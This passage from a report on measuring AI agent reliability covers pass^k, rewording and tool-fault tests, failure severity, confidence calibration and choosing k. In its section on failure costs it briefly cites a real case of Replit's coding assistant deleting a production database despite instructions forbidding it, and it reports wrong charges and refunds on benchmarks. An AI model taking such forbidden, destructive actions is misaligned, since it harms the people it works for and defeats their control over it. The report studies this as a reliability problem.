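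They also consider whether high accuracy could make a separate measure of reliability unnecessary. An agent that never fails is consistent, but for high-stakes autonomous work they would want 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before they stopped worrying about how failures are distributed. Even at 99.9%, an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would fail ten of them.

### Reworded requests and failing tools

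Real customers with the same problem describe it in different words, and the company's software may work for one customer and time out for another. τ-bench varies the wording from run to run, but its tools always work the same way.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) varied both the wording of requests and the behaviour of tools. It ran each of 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping twice under every combination of conditions. The lighter rewording used synonyms, different date formats and a different order of constraints. The heavier rewording added irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through the request. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heavier rewording.

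These percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs. Each task was run eight times at each level, so two tasks that always failed after rewording would be enough to explain the drop. Gupta recommends that companies expect 70% to 80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. Tests of two older models on 20 simulated tasks cannot support such a general rule.

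The effect of tool faults depended on their type. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when timeouts were the only fault, and in 93.75% when the only fault was a rate limit, where a service refuses requests that arrive too quickly. A simple agent that alternated between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. Agents can recover from some faults by retrying, and a benchmark without such faults cannot test whether they will.

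The Princeton study tested agents on five paraphrases of each task and, separately, with tools that failed with a probability of 20%. Most models handled the tool failures well but differed widely in how they handled paraphrases, especially on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions limits the effect of a misreading, while on GAIA a misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

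The customer's manner may matter too. Agarwal and colleagues ran a small test of 19 simulated conversations. The success rate on one task was 50% with some simulated personalities and 100% with others.

Pass^k can incorporate such variation. Gupta defines a "reliability surface", which gives pass^k at each level of rewording and tool faults. Pass^8 then measures how often an agent succeeds on all eight differently worded versions of a request when its tools sometimes fail. It is hard to choose wordings and faults that match those the agent will meet, and a company needs records of its own requests to do so.

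### What a failure costs

The share of tasks that an agent passes in all eight runs treats a task it failed once the same as a task it failed eight times. This makes sense if the first failure does all the damage. For example, an agent that pays the same supplier every month may lose the company a contract by missing one payment. If each failure adds about the same damage, the company should instead measure the expected number of failures, which depends only on pass^1.

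Pass^k also doesn't measure how serious each failure is. Rabanser and colleagues compare two imaginary file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents. Their pass^k could be identical, but most companies would prefer the first. The paper also cites a real case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

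GPT-4o read each run and rated the severity of any rule violations. Recent models broke the rules less often, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench. This method depends on GPT-4o's judgement, and a rare catastrophe may not occur in five runs of 26 tasks.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting separately how often the agent makes errors, how severe they are, how successfully it recovers from them and how long it takes to reach a safe state. It also advises companies to set minimum acceptable results before testing, so that they can't adjust the standard to suit the agent.

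### Whether an agent can tell when it will fail

An agent with a poor pass^k could still be useful if it recognised the requests it was likely to get wrong and handed them to a person. The Princeton researchers tested this by asking each agent, after it had finished, to rate its confidence of success from 0 to 100.

Such ratings can be right on average without being useful for individual tasks. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence, its average confidence matches its success rate, but users can't tell from the ratings which runs to check. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately. On τ-bench, however, most models' ratings separated successes from failures no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

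A rating at the end also comes too late to prevent a wrong refund. To work unsupervised, an agent would have to recognise the problem before it acts. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Claude labelled the runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the result suggests that a separate monitor could catch some failures that the agents overlook.

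### How to choose k

The choice of k determines how dependable an agent must be on a task for that task to contribute much to the score. A task contributes one half when p^k = 0.5, which gives the following success probabilities:

| k | Success probability at which a task contributes one half |
|---|---|
| 3 | 79.4% |
| 4 | 84.1% |
| 8 | 91.7% |
| 20 | 96.6% |
| 100 | 99.3% |

Many benchmarks use k = 3 or k = 4. At these values, an agent still gets substantial credit for a task it fails once in five or six attempts, which would be too often for most unsupervised work.

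A company can choose k from its own costs. Suppose each request the agent handles saves $5 of staff time, and each failure costs $100 to fix. If p is the agent's success rate, using the agent saves money when (1 − p) × $100 is less than $5, so p must be above 95%. The corresponding k is about 14, because an agent with a 95% success rate has about a 50% chance of succeeding in all of 14 independent runs. If a failure costs $10,000, p must be above 99.95%, and k would have to be about 1,400.

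At that level, repeated testing is impractical. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds more than 99.95% of the time on a single task, a company would need about 6,000 runs without a failure. It would do better to limit the damage a failure can cause, for example by requiring approval for large payments.

A smaller k can be enough to detect changes in an agent. Anthropic distinguishes tests of new abilities, which should start with low scores, from regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it did before and should have a pass rate near 100%. Tasks that an agent passes in every run are good candidates for a regression test after each update. Regression tests repeat exactly the same tasks, so the doubts about whether customers' requests resemble one another do not apply.

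### When results are cheap to check

Pass@k is the right measure when someone can easily identify a successful attempt, as a programmer with good tests can, and the failed attempts do no harm. The check must also be accurate. Suppose it accepts every correct result but also a tenth of the wrong ones, and the agent keeps trying until a result is accepted. On a task with a 60% success probability, the accepted result is correct 94% of the time. On a task with a 5% success probability, it is correct only 34% of the time, because the agent produces many more wrong results that the check can wrongly accept. Pass@k assumes a perfect check, so it would approach 100% for both tasks as k grows.

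Retries are also unsafe when an attempt changes something outside the agent's control. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat completed actions, including payments. Ordinary software prevents this by giving each request an identifier, which lets the receiving system ignore duplicates. An agent writes its request anew each time, so the second version may differ from the first and the receiving system may not recognize it as a duplicate.

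When checks and retries are safe, a company can treat them as part of the agent and measure pass^k for the whole system. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task on each attempt, a perfect check rejects every failure, and the agent gets up to three attempts. The system then succeeds 99.2% of the time. Its chance of completing the task eight times in a row is 94%, compared with 17% for the agent alone.
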